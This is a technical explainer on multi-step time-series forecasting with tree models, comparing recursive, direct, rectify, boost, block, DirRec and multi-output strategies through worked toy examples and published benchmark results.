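Bias and variance were small relative to the noise, so the strategies' total squared errors looked similar until the noise was removed. A forecaster testing on real data cannot remove the noise and may need many forecast dates to detect the same differences.

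Ben Taieb and Atiya did not test trees. Of the models they tested, nearest neighbours is the most similar, because it also forecasts an average of past outcomes. But it gives every lag equal weight when it measures similarity, while a tree chooses which lags to use. Its weighted average also changes gradually with the inputs, as a forest's forecast does but a single tree's does not. So the results are better evidence about forests than about single trees, and they are weaker evidence about boosting, which adds trees together instead of averaging similar days.

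### The best forecast that a strategy could make

A later paper by Green and colleagues, the source of the amplification factor, disputes both halves of the rule. It divides the expected squared error into noise, a structural gap, and estimation variance. The structural gap is the squared distance between the conditional mean and the best forecast the strategy could make with any choice of parameters. The estimation variance is the squared distance between that best forecast and the fitted model's forecast.

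For linear models, Green and colleagues say that both strategies have the same structural gap. Their proof covers a model with two lags that forecasts two steps ahead. If the one-step model has coefficients b₁ and b₂, iterating it gives a two-step model with coefficients b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. For any two coefficients in a direct model, some b₁ and b₂ reproduce them, because finding b₁ means solving a cubic equation, which always has a real solution.

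The result fails with one lag because the iterated coefficient is then b₁², which cannot be negative. Suppose that each value is −0.8 times the value two days earlier, plus noise. The best two-step forecast is −0.8 times the latest value, but recursion with one lag can do no better than forecast the mean. The same problem can occur with any odd number of lags, because the equation for b₁ then has an even degree and may have no real solution.

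For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues argue that recursion can have the smaller gap. Their example is a one-step model with a product of two lags:

ŷ(t+1) = b₁·y(t) + b₂·y(t−1) + b₃·y(t)·y(t−1)

Substituting this forecast back into the model gives the two-step forecast:

ŷ(t+2) = (b₁² + b₂)·y(t) + b₁b₂·y(t−1) + b₃(b₁ + b₂)·y(t)·y(t−1) + b₁b₃·y(t)² + b₃²·y(t)²·y(t−1)

The paper incorrectly gives the first two coefficients as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. With b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.3, the correct values are 0.55 and 0.15, but the printed formulas give 0.59 and 0.30. If the accompanying simulation used the printed formulas, its measured distances are also wrong. The main point still holds because the iterated model has five terms and a direct model of the same form has only three.

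That advantage depends on limiting the direct model to three terms. The iterated model has five terms but only three free parameters, so a direct model with all five terms could make every forecast that the iterated one can. A large direct forest or boosted model can approximate almost any function of its lags, so with enough data the extra terms give recursion little advantage. They matter more for small models, such as very shallow trees.

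A more serious problem is that the structural gap assumes the best available parameters, which ordinary one-step training does not search for. The earlier one-threshold example shows how much this can matter for a tree. In that example, sales average 6 after a quiet day, meaning one with sales of at most 5, and 3 after a busier day. The correct two-day-ahead forecasts are 3.93 and 5.52, respectively. A tree with the same split and leaf values of 5.52 and 3.93 would produce exactly these forecasts by recursion, so the structural gap is zero. After a quiet day it predicts 5.52, which is above 5, so its next forecast is 3.93. After a busy day it predicts 3.93 and then 5.52.

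But one-step training gives 6 and 3, because those are the correct forecasts for tomorrow. Recursion then forecasts 3 instead of 3.93 after a quiet day. Ben Taieb and Atiya's definition counts this error as bias, because they compare the strategy's actual forecasts with the conditional mean. In a related result, McElroy proves that direct and recursive forecasts are identical for linear models that use the whole past of the series, if both use the same parameters.

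Green and colleagues' experiment on real data has the same limitation. They used ETTm1, a public dataset of readings from an electricity transformer, and forecast two steps ahead from 50 lags. The neural networks had just two hidden units, so that model size would limit accuracy more than the amount of data would. Over 50 random seeds, recursion had lower average test error, but its error varied more from seed to seed.

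The recursive network was trained on the error of both steps, with its first forecast feeding into the second, rather than on one-step forecasts. The direct network output both steps at once, so the two outputs had to share two hidden units. The reported variance is the spread of the test error across seeds, not the spread of the forecasts across training samples. The experiment therefore shows that a very small network can benefit from iteration if its training takes the iteration into account, but it does not compare a one-step model with separate direct models.

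### When the model does not see everything

Fitting an iterated model to multi-step errors is a third option, between the recursive and direct strategies. In *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025), Somalwar, Lee and colleagues asked when multi-step prediction reduces the build-up of errors in linear systems. They extended the proofs to all three options in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026).

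If the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, the one-step model adds the least error in large samples, followed by the iterated model fitted to multi-step errors, and then the direct model. In a system with one variable, the three add nearly equal error as the coefficient approaches 1. For example, Ing's formulas for one lag show that, ten steps ahead, the direct strategy adds 2.08 times as much error as recursion when the coefficient is 0.9, but only 1.06 times as much when it is 0.99. In systems with several variables, the difference can remain.

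The order reverses if the forecaster sees only part of the system, or sees it with measurement noise. With unlimited data, the direct model then has the lowest error and the one-step model the highest, although ties are possible. This is because the direct model can have any coefficients for each step, while an iterated model fitted to multi-step errors is limited to coefficients produced by iterating a single one-step model. One-step training selects from the same limited set without accounting for errors at later steps.

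One of their examples shows the effect in a system with two variables. Each day both variables keep 90% of their value and receive new noise, and the first also adds the value of the second. The forecaster sees only the first variable, with measurement noise. A one-step regression on the latest observation estimates a coefficient of 0.99, because the hidden second variable keeps pushing the first in the same direction. Recursion applies this coefficient at every step, as if the push would continue.

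| Steps ahead | Share of today's value kept by recursion | Best share | Extra squared error from recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 70% | 7% |
| 30 | 72% | 17% | 30% |

The direct strategy learns the best share separately for each step. Adding lags would also help, because the change between recent observations gives information about the hidden variable.

Somalwar and colleagues found the predicted order in simulations of 2,500 datasets for each system. They found the same order in both situations for a system with a squared term, using 200 datasets of 300 points. But every model was linear in its inputs, and in the fully observed case those inputs included the squared variable. That test is therefore weak evidence about trees, which have to learn the shape of the function from the data.

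The result about missing information is more likely to carry over to tree models, because its proof depends only on which forecasts each strategy can produce. Iterating a fixed tree model always gives some function of the latest lags, and a flexible direct model can learn that function or a better one. This agrees with simulations by Green and colleagues, in which the direct strategy tended to do better when measurement noise was large, and recursion tended to do better when shocks to the process itself were large.

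### How a tree changes the variance

The amplification factor also assumes that the forecast changes smoothly with the parameters, which for a tree are its thresholds and leaf values. Suppose the thresholds are fixed. At each step the predicted lags lead to one leaf, so a recursive forecast follows a path of leaves, and the forecast for step h is the value of the last leaf. A small change in an earlier leaf value has no effect on the final forecast if the path stays the same.

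With a fixed path, the h-step forecast therefore has the variance of one leaf value, and the amplification factor is about 1 at every horizon. A direct tree with equally large leaves has a higher variance because it averages targets that contain several days of noise. In the threshold example, the noise variance is 4 one day ahead and 5.92 two days ahead, so with 100 rows in each leaf, the variance of the two-day forecast is 0.04 for the recursive strategy and 0.059 for the direct one.

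The recursive strategy amplifies variance when a change in one forecast moves the next forecast to a different leaf. The toy shop's tree forecast 6 for day 10. Its first test is whether lag 1 is below 6.5, so its forecast for day 11 is 7.67 if the day 10 forecast is below 6.5 and 3 otherwise. Suppose 6, 7.67 and 3 are the true averages, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and each leaf contains n rows. Across training samples, the day 10 forecast then varies around 6 with a standard deviation of 2/√n. In some samples it exceeds 6.5, and the day 11 forecast drops from about 7.67 to about 3. The table compares the two-step recursive forecast with that of a direct tree whose leaf contains the same number of rows.

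| Rows per leaf | Chance that the path switches | Recursive variance | Direct variance | Squared bias of recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 5.65 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 11% | 2.22 | 0.37 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 3.40 |
| 400 | almost 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.51 |

With small leaves, recursion has high variance and little bias. With large leaves, the usual rule holds, and recursion has more bias and less variance than direct forecasting. Actual sales on day 10 have a 40% probability of exceeding 6.5, so the correct two-step forecast is 5.79. A tree with small leaves switches paths in 31% of training samples, so its forecasts average close to 5.79, although each one is near either 7.67 or 3. A tree with large leaves is more biased because it almost always forecasts 7.67.

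The amplification factor does not capture any of the switching, because it measures how the forecast responds to very small changes in the parameters, and these almost never move a path to another leaf. For this tree the factor is 1 in every row of the table, but with 25 rows per leaf the two-step variance is 14 times the one-step variance of 0.16.

The size of the effect depends on how close the forecasts come to a threshold and how large the jump is there. In the example with one threshold, the first forecast is 6, the threshold is 5 and the jump is 3. With these values, recursion has a lower variance than the direct tree even with only 4 rows per leaf (1.16 against 1.48).

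A forest's forecast changes more gradually than a single tree's, because a small change in the average forecast it feeds back as the next lag sends only a few of its trees to a different leaf. Its response is then nearly linear, so the two-step reasoning for smooth models applies again, provided that the slope is measured over a distance as large as the typical error. With millions of training rows, a global model can estimate its leaf values precisely, so its recursive forecasts should vary little between training samples, but any plug-in error remains. A forest trained on one short series is more affected by switching between leaves, but the direct strategy also loses the largest share of its training rows on such a series.

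## Can recursion be corrected, or the two strategies combined?

Plug-in error arises because recursion feeds back a single forecast as if it were certain. The most direct correction keeps the one-step model but accounts for the forecast's uncertainty at each step.

### Simulating many futures

The forecaster generates many possible futures, called sample paths, instead of one:

1. Train a one-step model. Collect its residuals, the actual values minus the forecasts, on data held back from training.
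2. Forecast the next day, add a randomly chosen residual, and append the sum to the series.
3. Repeat until the path reaches step H.
4. Generate several hundred paths and average them at each step.

The toy shop's tree shows how this changes a forecast. Its residuals on its seven training rows were 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0, −0.67 and −1. The recursive forecast was 6 for day 10 and 7.67 for day 11. Adding any of the last six residuals to 6 keeps day 10 below the tree's threshold of 6.5, so the forecast for day 11 is still 7.67. Adding 1 raises day 10 to 7, and the forecast for day 11 drops to 3. The average day 11 forecast over all seven cases is 7.0.

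In the earlier example with one threshold, sales average 6 after a quiet day and 3 after a busier one. Recursion from a quiet day forecasts 3 at step 2 and 6 at step 3. With enough paths, simulation gives the conditional means, 3.93 and 5.03. At step 2, averaging the tree's output over 100 paths typically gives an error of 0.14, compared with 0.04 over 1,000 paths.

The same paths give prediction intervals. At each step, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the paths should contain the actual value 80% of the time. The forecaster can also get an interval for a weekly total by adding up each path over the week and taking percentiles of the sums. This accounts for the relationship between errors on neighbouring days. For the series in which 90% of the gap from the usual level remains the next day, the error in a seven-day total has a standard deviation of 9.5. Treating the seven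 errors as unrelated would give 4.4.

Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand forecasting*, obtain intervals by training LightGBM models to predict quantiles of a carmaker's monthly demand and averaging the recursive and direct forecasts. A quantile is a level that demand should stay below with a given probability. The quantiles for separate months are not enough to determine an interval for total demand over those months.

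Ben Taieb and colleagues note that forecasters prefer resampled residuals to simulated noise from a formula because they require no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. They still require others:

- Errors on different days are independent.
- Their distribution is the same whatever the inputs. In a global model this is rarely true, because a product that sells 50 units a day has larger errors than one that sells 2. The forecaster can draw residuals from the same product or rescale them.
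- The collected residuals are as large as future errors will be. A deep tree's training residuals are too small.

If the residuals in the threshold example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of the correct 2, the simulated forecast for step 2 would be 3.48, only about halfway from the recursive forecast to the conditional mean. The intervals would also be too narrow. Even with residuals of the right size, the intervals leave out the model's estimation error, because every path uses the same fitted model. For the same reason, simulation cannot remove the bias of a poor one-step model.

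The method needs only one training run and works with any tree model. Prediction time grows in proportion to the number of paths. For the M5 data, 100 paths over 28 days require 85 million forecasts.

### Training on the model's own predictions

Simulation does not help if a one-step model performs badly on its own predictions because they look unlike its training data. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, address that mismatch by adding predicted inputs to the training table. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, works as follows:

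1. Train a one-step model on the usual table.
2. Run it recursively through each training series.
3. Pair each set of predicted inputs with the value that actually came next, and add these pairs to the table.
4. Retrain on the enlarged table and return to 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the model with the lowest multi-step error on held-back series.

If the toy tree starts from days 1 and 2 and forecasts the remaining seven days, one round adds these rows:

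| Target day | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.67 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.67 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 7.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.67 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Days 6 and 9 have identical inputs but targets of 7 and 3. The tree had forecast 6 for day 8, when the shop sold 8, so the row for day 9 pairs that forecast with the sales that followed a busier day. Venkatraman (2017), a thesis that develops the method further, warns that such conflicts can prevent the method from finding a good model. It suggests dropping points where the predicted path has moved far from the real one.

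Noise makes these conflicts worse. In the threshold example, a recursive path from a quiet day runs 6, 3, 6. The actual values that follow those forecasts average 3.93, 5.03 and 4.44. In the ordinary table, values near 6 are followed by 3 on average. Nothing in a row distinguishes a predicted 6 from an observed 6, so the retrained tree predicts a compromise. This reduces the plug-in error at later steps but makes the forecast for tomorrow worse.

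The theory applies only loosely to trees. Venkatraman proves that training on predictions can make an unstable model's error grow in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. That proof covers linear and kernel models. A more general guarantee requires new training series in every round, but the experiments reused the same ones.

The thesis also tested random forests, which tended to overfit as the rounds went on. It therefore limited the depth and number of trees and, as the table grew, raised the minimum leaf size to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. The average multi-step error fell by 76% on video of a beach, 66% on video of a flag and 35% on a simulated cart balancing a pole, but by only 6% on video of a fire and 0.3% on a simulated helicopter.

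These series contain far less random noise than daily sales, so most of the error came from the model and could be corrected. The gains on retail data would probably be smaller.

The method can also stabilise an explosive model. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* (Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues), a linear model of a toy racing car multiplied errors by up to 1.0122 per step, which compounds to about 38 times over 300 steps. Retraining lowered the factor to 0.9986 and cut the error at 300 steps by 95%. This benefit matters less for a forest, whose predictions cannot explode.

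Each round adds nearly a full copy of the original table. After 20 rounds on the M5 data, the table would have about 1.2 billion rows, and the rounds cannot run in parallel. This makes the method more practical for small datasets.

### Rectify: a direct model of the recursive errors

A forecaster can also leave the recursive model alone and learn its mistakes. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, call this strategy rectify:

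1. Train a one-step model.
2. Make recursive forecasts from many past dates, and subtract each forecast from the actual value.
3. For each step h, train a separate model to predict that error from the lags known on the forecast date.
4. Add the predicted error to the new recursive forecast.

In the threshold example, the two-step recursive forecast's errors average 0.93 after a quiet day and −0.48 after a busier one. A correction tree with one split at 5 fits both averages and removes the plug-in error. Unlike simulation, rectify can also correct errors from missing lags or a poorly fitted one-step model, if the correction model's inputs predict those errors.

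A direct model could learn the same forecasts, so the benefit of rectify depends on how much the recursive model already gets right. The recursive model's errors contain the same future noise as the sales, but their predictable part is usually simpler. Suppose the recursive model is nearly correct and the noise variance two steps ahead is 5.92. With 200 training rows, a correction tree may need only one leaf, whose average has a variance of 0.03. If a direct tree needs 20 leaves of 10 rows to describe the whole pattern, each leaf's average has a variance of 0.59. Rectify also includes the variance of the recursive forecast, so it is most useful when that variance is small.

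Any regression model, including LightGBM, can make the corrections. Nixtla's tutorial *Rectify Strategy for Multi-Step Forecasts* trains the correction models on cross-validation errors, which come from forecasts of days the forecasting model has not seen. Training errors would be too small, especially for a deep forest, and so would corrections learned from them.

In the tutorial's example, the correction reduced the average absolute error from 4.87 to 0.33 on eight artificial series. But the base forecast repeated the previous week on series with a steady upward trend, so almost any correction would have helped. The tutorial also uses the final value of the training data as an input for every past forecast date. On real data, a forecaster should use the latest value available on each date.

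Rectify needs H + 1 training runs, plus any needed to produce the past forecasts. When there are few past forecasts, Nixtla recommends one correction model for all steps, with the step number as an input. *TEFL* (2026) applies a related idea to neural networks by adding a module that learns from the network's past errors. The method trains the forecasting network alone at first, because an untrained network's errors are a poor guide.

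Ben Taieb and Hyndman tested rectify on simulated series and on data from two forecasting competitions, M3 and NN5. They found that it was always better than, or about as good as, the better of the recursive and direct strategies.

### The boost strategy

Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts*, made the corrections deliberately small. They start with a linear autoregression, because many real series are close to linear and a linear model has low variance. The procedure is:

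1. Fit a linear model with p lags by least squares.
2. For step h, compute the recursive forecast of this linear model for every past date. This is the starting forecast.
3. Subtract the current forecast from the actual values to get residuals.
4. For every pair of lags known on the forecast date, fit a weak model to the residuals. Choose the pair that reduces the squared error most.
5. Multiply that model's output by a small constant ν and add it to the current forecast.
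6. Return to 3 for a chosen number of rounds, then repeat from 2 for the next step.

The final forecast for step h is

ŷ(T+h) = linear recursive forecast + ν·(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_I)

where each l is a weak model of two lags and I is the number of rounds for that step. The weak models are penalised splines, smooth curves with a limit on how much they can bend. Three restrictions therefore keep the variance down: the splines are nearly rigid, each uses only two lags, and ν shrinks its contribution. The number of rounds controls the balance between bias and variance, and cross-validation can choose it.

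Searching over pairs takes a lot of computation. With 10 lags there are 45 pairs, so running 100 rounds for each of 18 steps requires 81,000 spline fits, though each one is small.

In simulations, Ben Taieb and Hyndman compared the boost strategy with recursive and direct neural networks on 1,000 series from a nonlinear process and 1,000 from a linear one. With 50 or 100 observations, variance was about ten times as large as squared bias. The boost strategy had the lowest variance on the nonlinear process and about the same variance as recursion on the linear one. With 400 observations of the nonlinear process, its bias was higher than with the shorter series, and its total error was similar to that of the recursive network and still lower than that of the direct one.

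They then used real data from the two competitions. They measured accuracy with sMAPE, which expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual value.

| | M3 | NN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 339 monthly | 111 daily |
| Observations per series | 117–126 | 735 |
| Steps ahead | 18 | 56 |
| Recursive neural network | 11.93 | 22.75 |
| Direct neural network | 12.63 | 21.86 |
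| Boost strategy | 11.70 | 21.51 |

Recursion beat the direct strategy on M3 and lost to it on NN5. Ben Taieb and Hyndman suggest this is because the M3 series are short and very noisy, while the NN5 series are longer and less noisy. This fits the theory that direct models need more data to control their variance. But the datasets also differ in frequency and horizon, and the forecasters differenced only the M3 series that appeared to have a trend, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length or noise.

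The boost strategy had the lowest average error on both datasets, but its advantage was more consistent on NN5. On M3 it was slightly worse than both networks at one and two months ahead and did better mainly at longer horizons. Its average rank among the three methods there was 1.92, barely better than recursion's 1.95. On NN5 it had the lowest error in all eight forecast weeks, with an average rank of 1.73 against 2.05 for the direct network.

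The experiment does not include a linear recursive model on its own, so it does not show how much the corrections added. Some of the improvement may come from replacing a neural network with a linear model rather than from combining two strategies.

The method does not depend on splines. Ben Taieb and Hyndman mention two-leaf trees as a common weak model, and trees with two levels of splits also limit each interaction to two lags. XGBoost and LightGBM accept a starting forecast for every row, so a forecaster can supply the linear recursive forecast and let shallow trees learn the corrections. The linear part could follow a trend beyond the training range, which trees alone cannot do, but it could also bring back explosive forecasts if its estimated coefficients were unstable. Ben Taieb and Hyndman did not test this version.

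### Forecasting in blocks

The remaining methods change how many steps a model forecasts at a time and what inputs it uses. A block strategy forecasts s consecutive steps from observed values, appends all s forecasts to the series, and repeats. With a 28-day horizon and blocks of seven, the model feeds its predictions back three times, compared with 27 for one-step recursion. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026), a study of neural networks, describes this as direct forecasting within a block and recursion across blocks.

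In the threshold example, forecasting in blocks of two steps reduces plug-in error. From a quiet day, the first block gives the correct forecasts, 6 and 3.93. The second block starts from 3.93, which is also below the threshold, so it repeats 6 and 3.93. The conditional means at steps 3 and 4 are 5.03 and 4.44. The squared error added at step 3 is 0.94, the same as with ordinary recursion, but at step 4 it falls from 2.08 to 0.27.

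Any tree library can forecast in blocks of s steps by running s direct models again for each block, with earlier forecasts as inputs. Ben Taieb and colleagues also describe a version without feedback, in which a separate model forecasts each block from observed values. At the extreme, a single block covers the whole horizon. The forecaster should tune the block length on the full horizon, since a test of the first block alone would not include any recursion.

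### DirRec: direct models that use earlier forecasts

DirRec trains a separate model for each step, like the direct strategy, but adds the forecasts for all earlier steps to the inputs. With 28 lags, the model for day 1 has 28 inputs and the model for day 28 has 55.

Its effect depends on which values the models are trained on for the intermediate days. Ben Taieb and colleagues write the training equation with observed values. The model for step 2 then learns from actual sales on the day before its target, so it is a one-step model with an extra lag. In the threshold example, it learns that sales average 3 after a busy day. When it receives the forecast of 6, it predicts 3, as recursion does.

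If the training table contains past forecasts instead, the step 2 model learns the average value that followed a forecast of 6, which is 3.93. This removes the plug-in error. Green and colleagues' *Stratify* lists DirRec as unbiased in large samples, which is true of this version but not generally of the version trained on observed values. In scikit-learn, RegressorChain trains on observed values by default but can use cross-validated predictions instead.

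When DirRec is trained on forecasts, its extra inputs add no new information, because every forecast is a function of the original lags. They can still help a tree by giving it, in one column, a useful combination of lags that might otherwise require many splits. DirRec also needs as many models as the direct strategy, and they must forecast one after another.

### Trees with several outputs per leaf

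Each leaf of a multi-output tree stores an average for every step ahead, instead of the single average in an ordinary leaf, so one tree forecasts the whole horizon from observed lags. The training algorithm evaluates each split by the squared error summed over all the steps.

Five rows of the toy table for direct forecasting have all three targets. Before any split, their squared errors sum to 73.2. Splitting on whether the latest value is below 6.5 reduces the sum to 45.3, and splitting on whether the value one day earlier is below 5.5 reduces it to 27.7, so the tree uses the second split. On day 9 its leaf gives forecasts of 4, 7.5 and 2.5, while the separate direct trees gave 6, 7 and 2.5.

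The forecast for tomorrow changed most because the chosen split mainly helps the two later days. The latest value is usually more important for near steps than for distant ones, so shared splits can make short-term forecasts less accurate. More splits reduce this problem if the table has enough rows. Every row also needs a target for every step, so the one-day forecast has H − 1 fewer training rows than it would with a separate model.

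Ben Taieb and colleagues argue that forecasting all steps together preserves the dependence between future values. Under squared error, though, the best forecast for each day is its conditional mean, regardless of how the days depend on one another. Any gain in accuracy from forecasting the steps together must therefore come from estimating those means better.

Random forests in scikit-learn support several outputs per leaf, and XGBoost and CatBoost offer this as an option. A wrapper that trains a separate boosted model for each output implements the direct strategy.

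### The step number as an input

A single model with one output can also forecast the whole horizon if the step number h is an input. The forecaster stacks the direct training tables and adds a column for h. For example, the first row of the toy table becomes three rows with the same two lags, the step numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the targets 8, 4 and 6. The three tables, with seven, six and five rows, become one table with 18 rows.

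If weekday and price affect sales equally at every step, the model can then estimate their effects from all the rows and split on h only where the steps differ. But it may split on h too rarely. In the linear series with a coefficient of 0.9, suppose sales are 5 above their usual level today. The conditional mean is 4.5 above that level tomorrow and 1.7 above it on day 10. A model that ignored h would forecast about 2.9 above it on all ten days.

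Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, study this approach with neural networks whose forecast is a smooth function of h. In the noisiest simulations, their model had 40% to 55% less estimation variance than separate direct models on all three processes tested. Recursion still had lower total error on the linear process.

They also prove that their model has a lower variance than separate direct models or a model with several outputs. However, the comparison with several outputs relies on training targets at every moment of the horizon, and daily sales data has targets only for whole days. Trees also produce a step function of h instead of a smooth one. Sharing data across steps probably helps trees too, but these results do not show by how much.

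The table compares the costs for a 28-day horizon.

| Method | Models to train | Training table | Rounds of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | One row per date | 28 |
| Blocks of seven, direct models | 7 | One row per date | 4 |
| DirRec | 28 | One row per date, more inputs at each step | 28 |
| Several outputs per leaf | 1 | One row per date, 28 targets | 1 |
| Step number as an input | 1 | 28 rows per date | 1 |

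Stacking all 28 tables for the M5 data would give about 1.6 billion rows. A forecaster can keep the table at its original size by choosing a few steps at random for each date.

### Why separate direct models can give a jagged forecast

If sales are likely to rise or fall smoothly, the forecast curve should be smooth too. But Ben Taieb and colleagues point out that direct models can produce a broken curve, because the forecaster trains each one independently. The forecast for day 9 may be too high and the forecast for day 10 too low, since the two trees have different splits and average different past days.

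In the earlier linear series, when today's sales are 5 above the usual level, the conditional mean falls by only 0.19 between steps 9 and 10. If each direct tree forecasts the average of 25 past outcomes and the two trees use entirely different past days, the estimated change between the steps has a standard deviation of 0.60, so the forecast curve will often rise when it should fall. If both trees use the same 25 days, most of the noise cancels and the standard deviation is 0.20.

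Trees with several outputs per leaf get this benefit automatically, because each leaf averages complete sequences of days. In a block strategy, they keep the curve smooth within each block, but it can still jump between blocks. If the step number h is an input, the forecast changes only where a tree splits on h or where another input, such as the weekday, changes.

Rectify and the boost strategy start from a recursive forecast curve, which is usually smoother than a direct one. They then correct each step separately, so strong corrections can make the curve jagged. DirRec passes information from one step to the next but does not require neighbouring forecasts to be close.

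A jagged forecast curve can be as accurate as a smooth one. If a shop needs only the weekly total, unrelated errors in the daily forecasts partly cancel, while an error that all seven forecasts share adds up in full.

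## What do benchmark comparisons with tree models find?

The bias and variance of recursive and direct forecasts from tree models depend on the series, the amount of data and the size of the trees, so theory does not determine which strategy is more accurate. A forecaster can find out for a particular dataset by running both strategies on it. Few published experiments do this with trees, and details of the set-up can change which strategy appears more accurate.

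### How to run a fair comparison

The most damaging mistake is to score a recursive model with real lags. Suppose the toy shop sells 7, 3 and 8 units on days 10 to 12. The table uses the same one-step and direct trees as before. In the "real lags" column, the one-step tree receives each day's actual sales before it forecasts the next day.

| Day | Actual sales | One-step tree, real lags | Recursive | Direct |
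|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 7.67 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.67 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.44 | 3.56 | 3.50 |

The one-step tree forecasts day 11 correctly because its input includes the fact that day 10 was busy, which nobody could have known on day 9. The recursive and direct strategies did about equally badly, but using real lags makes the recursive one look eight times as accurate.

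The distortion remains even with a long series and a perfect model. In the linear series where 90% of the gap from the usual level remains the next day, a perfect recursive model given real lags has a squared error of 1 at every step. The best possible forecast has a true squared error of 3.29, averaged over ten steps. A perfect direct model would therefore appear to have more than three times the squared error of the recursive one, although the two make identical forecasts when the recursive model uses its own predictions as lags.

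A test also needs many forecast dates, because one unusual week can decide the result if there is only one. Rolling-origin evaluation provides them, but forecasts from neighbouring dates cover mostly the same days. Ben Taieb and colleagues made three forecasts for each series, starting a week apart and ending on the same day. These covered 56, 49 and 42 days, so only one reached steps 50 to 56. Nahrendorf and colleagues used seven six-month test periods within one year, which gives 42 monthly forecasts per series but covers only 12 different months.

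The forecaster should report the error separately for each step, because squared error grows with the horizon, so an average mostly reflects the later steps. Suppose one strategy has 10% less squared error than the other in the linear series on days 1 to 3 and 5% more on days 4 to 10. Its ten-day average error is 2.6% higher, but a shop that restocks every three days should prefer it.

Both strategies should also get the same search over settings, scored on the full horizon with predicted lags. Direct models' targets get noisier as the horizon grows, so the model for day 28 may need larger leaves than the model for day 1. Using the one-step model's settings for every direct model therefore favours recursion. The best number of lags can also differ between the strategies, as it did for linear models.

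Inputs that use future values are harder to spot. For example, Nahrendorf and colleagues average orders over the three months before the target month. This uses no future values when forecasting one month ahead. But six months ahead, all three months are still in the future, so a direct model has to use the average of the three months ending on the forecast date instead, and a recursive model has to compute the average from its own forecasts.

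The forecaster should choose between the recursive and direct strategies on one period and report the chosen strategy's error on a later one. The test should also include a simple benchmark, such as repeating the latest value, since both strategies may do worse than that.

### Recursive against direct

Nahrendorf and colleagues tested recursive and direct forecasting with LightGBM on 12 years of monthly orders for one car brand. They forecast six months ahead at five levels of detail, from the brand's total to single product types in single markets. They trained the models on monthly changes and retrained them for each test period. The table gives the typical forecast error, based on squared errors, as a multiple of the typical month-to-month change, so lower is better. The DirRec column is for a method that trains a separate model for each month ahead and also gives it the forecasts for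 earlier months.

| Level | Series | Direct | Recursive | DirRec | Average of the three | Best simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 1 | 1.145 | 0.750 | 1.267 | 1.020 | 0.640 |
| Market | 23 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| Market and product cluster | 115 | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.804 | 0.546 | 0.608 |
| Market and product line | 412 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.675 | 0.436 | 0.579 |
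| Market and product type | 4,386 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.478 | 0.516 | 0.539 |

The direct and recursive errors are within about 5% of each other except at the brand level, where the direct error is 53% higher. Neither strategy is consistently better at the other levels. The brand-level result fits the theory, because direct models lose the most accuracy when they have only one short series to learn from. But seven overlapping test periods for one series are weak evidence, and repeating last month's orders was more accurate than all the LightGBM forecasts at that level.

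Recursion did better when Nahrendorf and colleagues scored five quantiles instead of a single forecast. Its error was 10% to 27% lower than the direct strategy's at every quantile. They trained a separate model for each quantile, and each recursive model apparently feeds back its own output. The model for the 97.5% quantile then receives exceptionally good values for every earlier month, which should make the ranges for later months too wide. Recursion's good score may therefore depend on this dataset.

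Their direct models show why separate models might help. One month ahead, the most useful inputs included recent orders, unfilled orders and dealers' stocks. Six months ahead, the company's sales targets and visits to its online car configurator mattered more. A direct strategy can learn different weights for each month ahead, whereas a recursive model has only one set. At most levels in the table, this advantage is too small to outweigh the direct strategy's disadvantages.

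Islam and Mohammed's results favour the direct strategy more clearly for the marketplace total, but few retailers forecast a total with a model trained on its parts.

Experiments with other models also give mixed results. In an early large comparison, Ben Taieb and colleagues (2011) used nearest neighbours to forecast the next 56 days of withdrawals from 111 British cash machines, using two years of daily data from the NN5 forecasting competition. They tested 12 set-ups on two periods each, varying how they removed seasonal patterns, chose lags and combined models. Recursion had a lower error than the direct strategy in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

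The table compares their best set-up with two other models of the same cash withdrawals, a Gaussian process regression and a neural network. Gaussian process regression forecasts from past cases, weighting each by its similarity to the current one. Ben Taieb and colleagues quote its figures from earlier work on the same test period. The neural network is the one that Ben Taieb and Hyndman compared with their boost strategy. All errors are sMAPE percentages, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

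| Model | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| Gaussian process regression | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Neural network | 22.8 | 21.9 |

On the same data, recursion does better with two models and the direct strategy does better with a third. A result from one type of model is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of these three is a tree model.

Even so, many forecasters choose the direct strategy for theoretical reasons. *Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (2026) trains a separate LightGBM model for each horizon to forecast border waiting times, because errors can accumulate in recursive forecasts. It also argues that demand and staffing change on different time scales, so a forecast for 120 minutes ahead may need a different model from one for 15 minutes. This second argument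 is similar to the finding about inputs in the car data.

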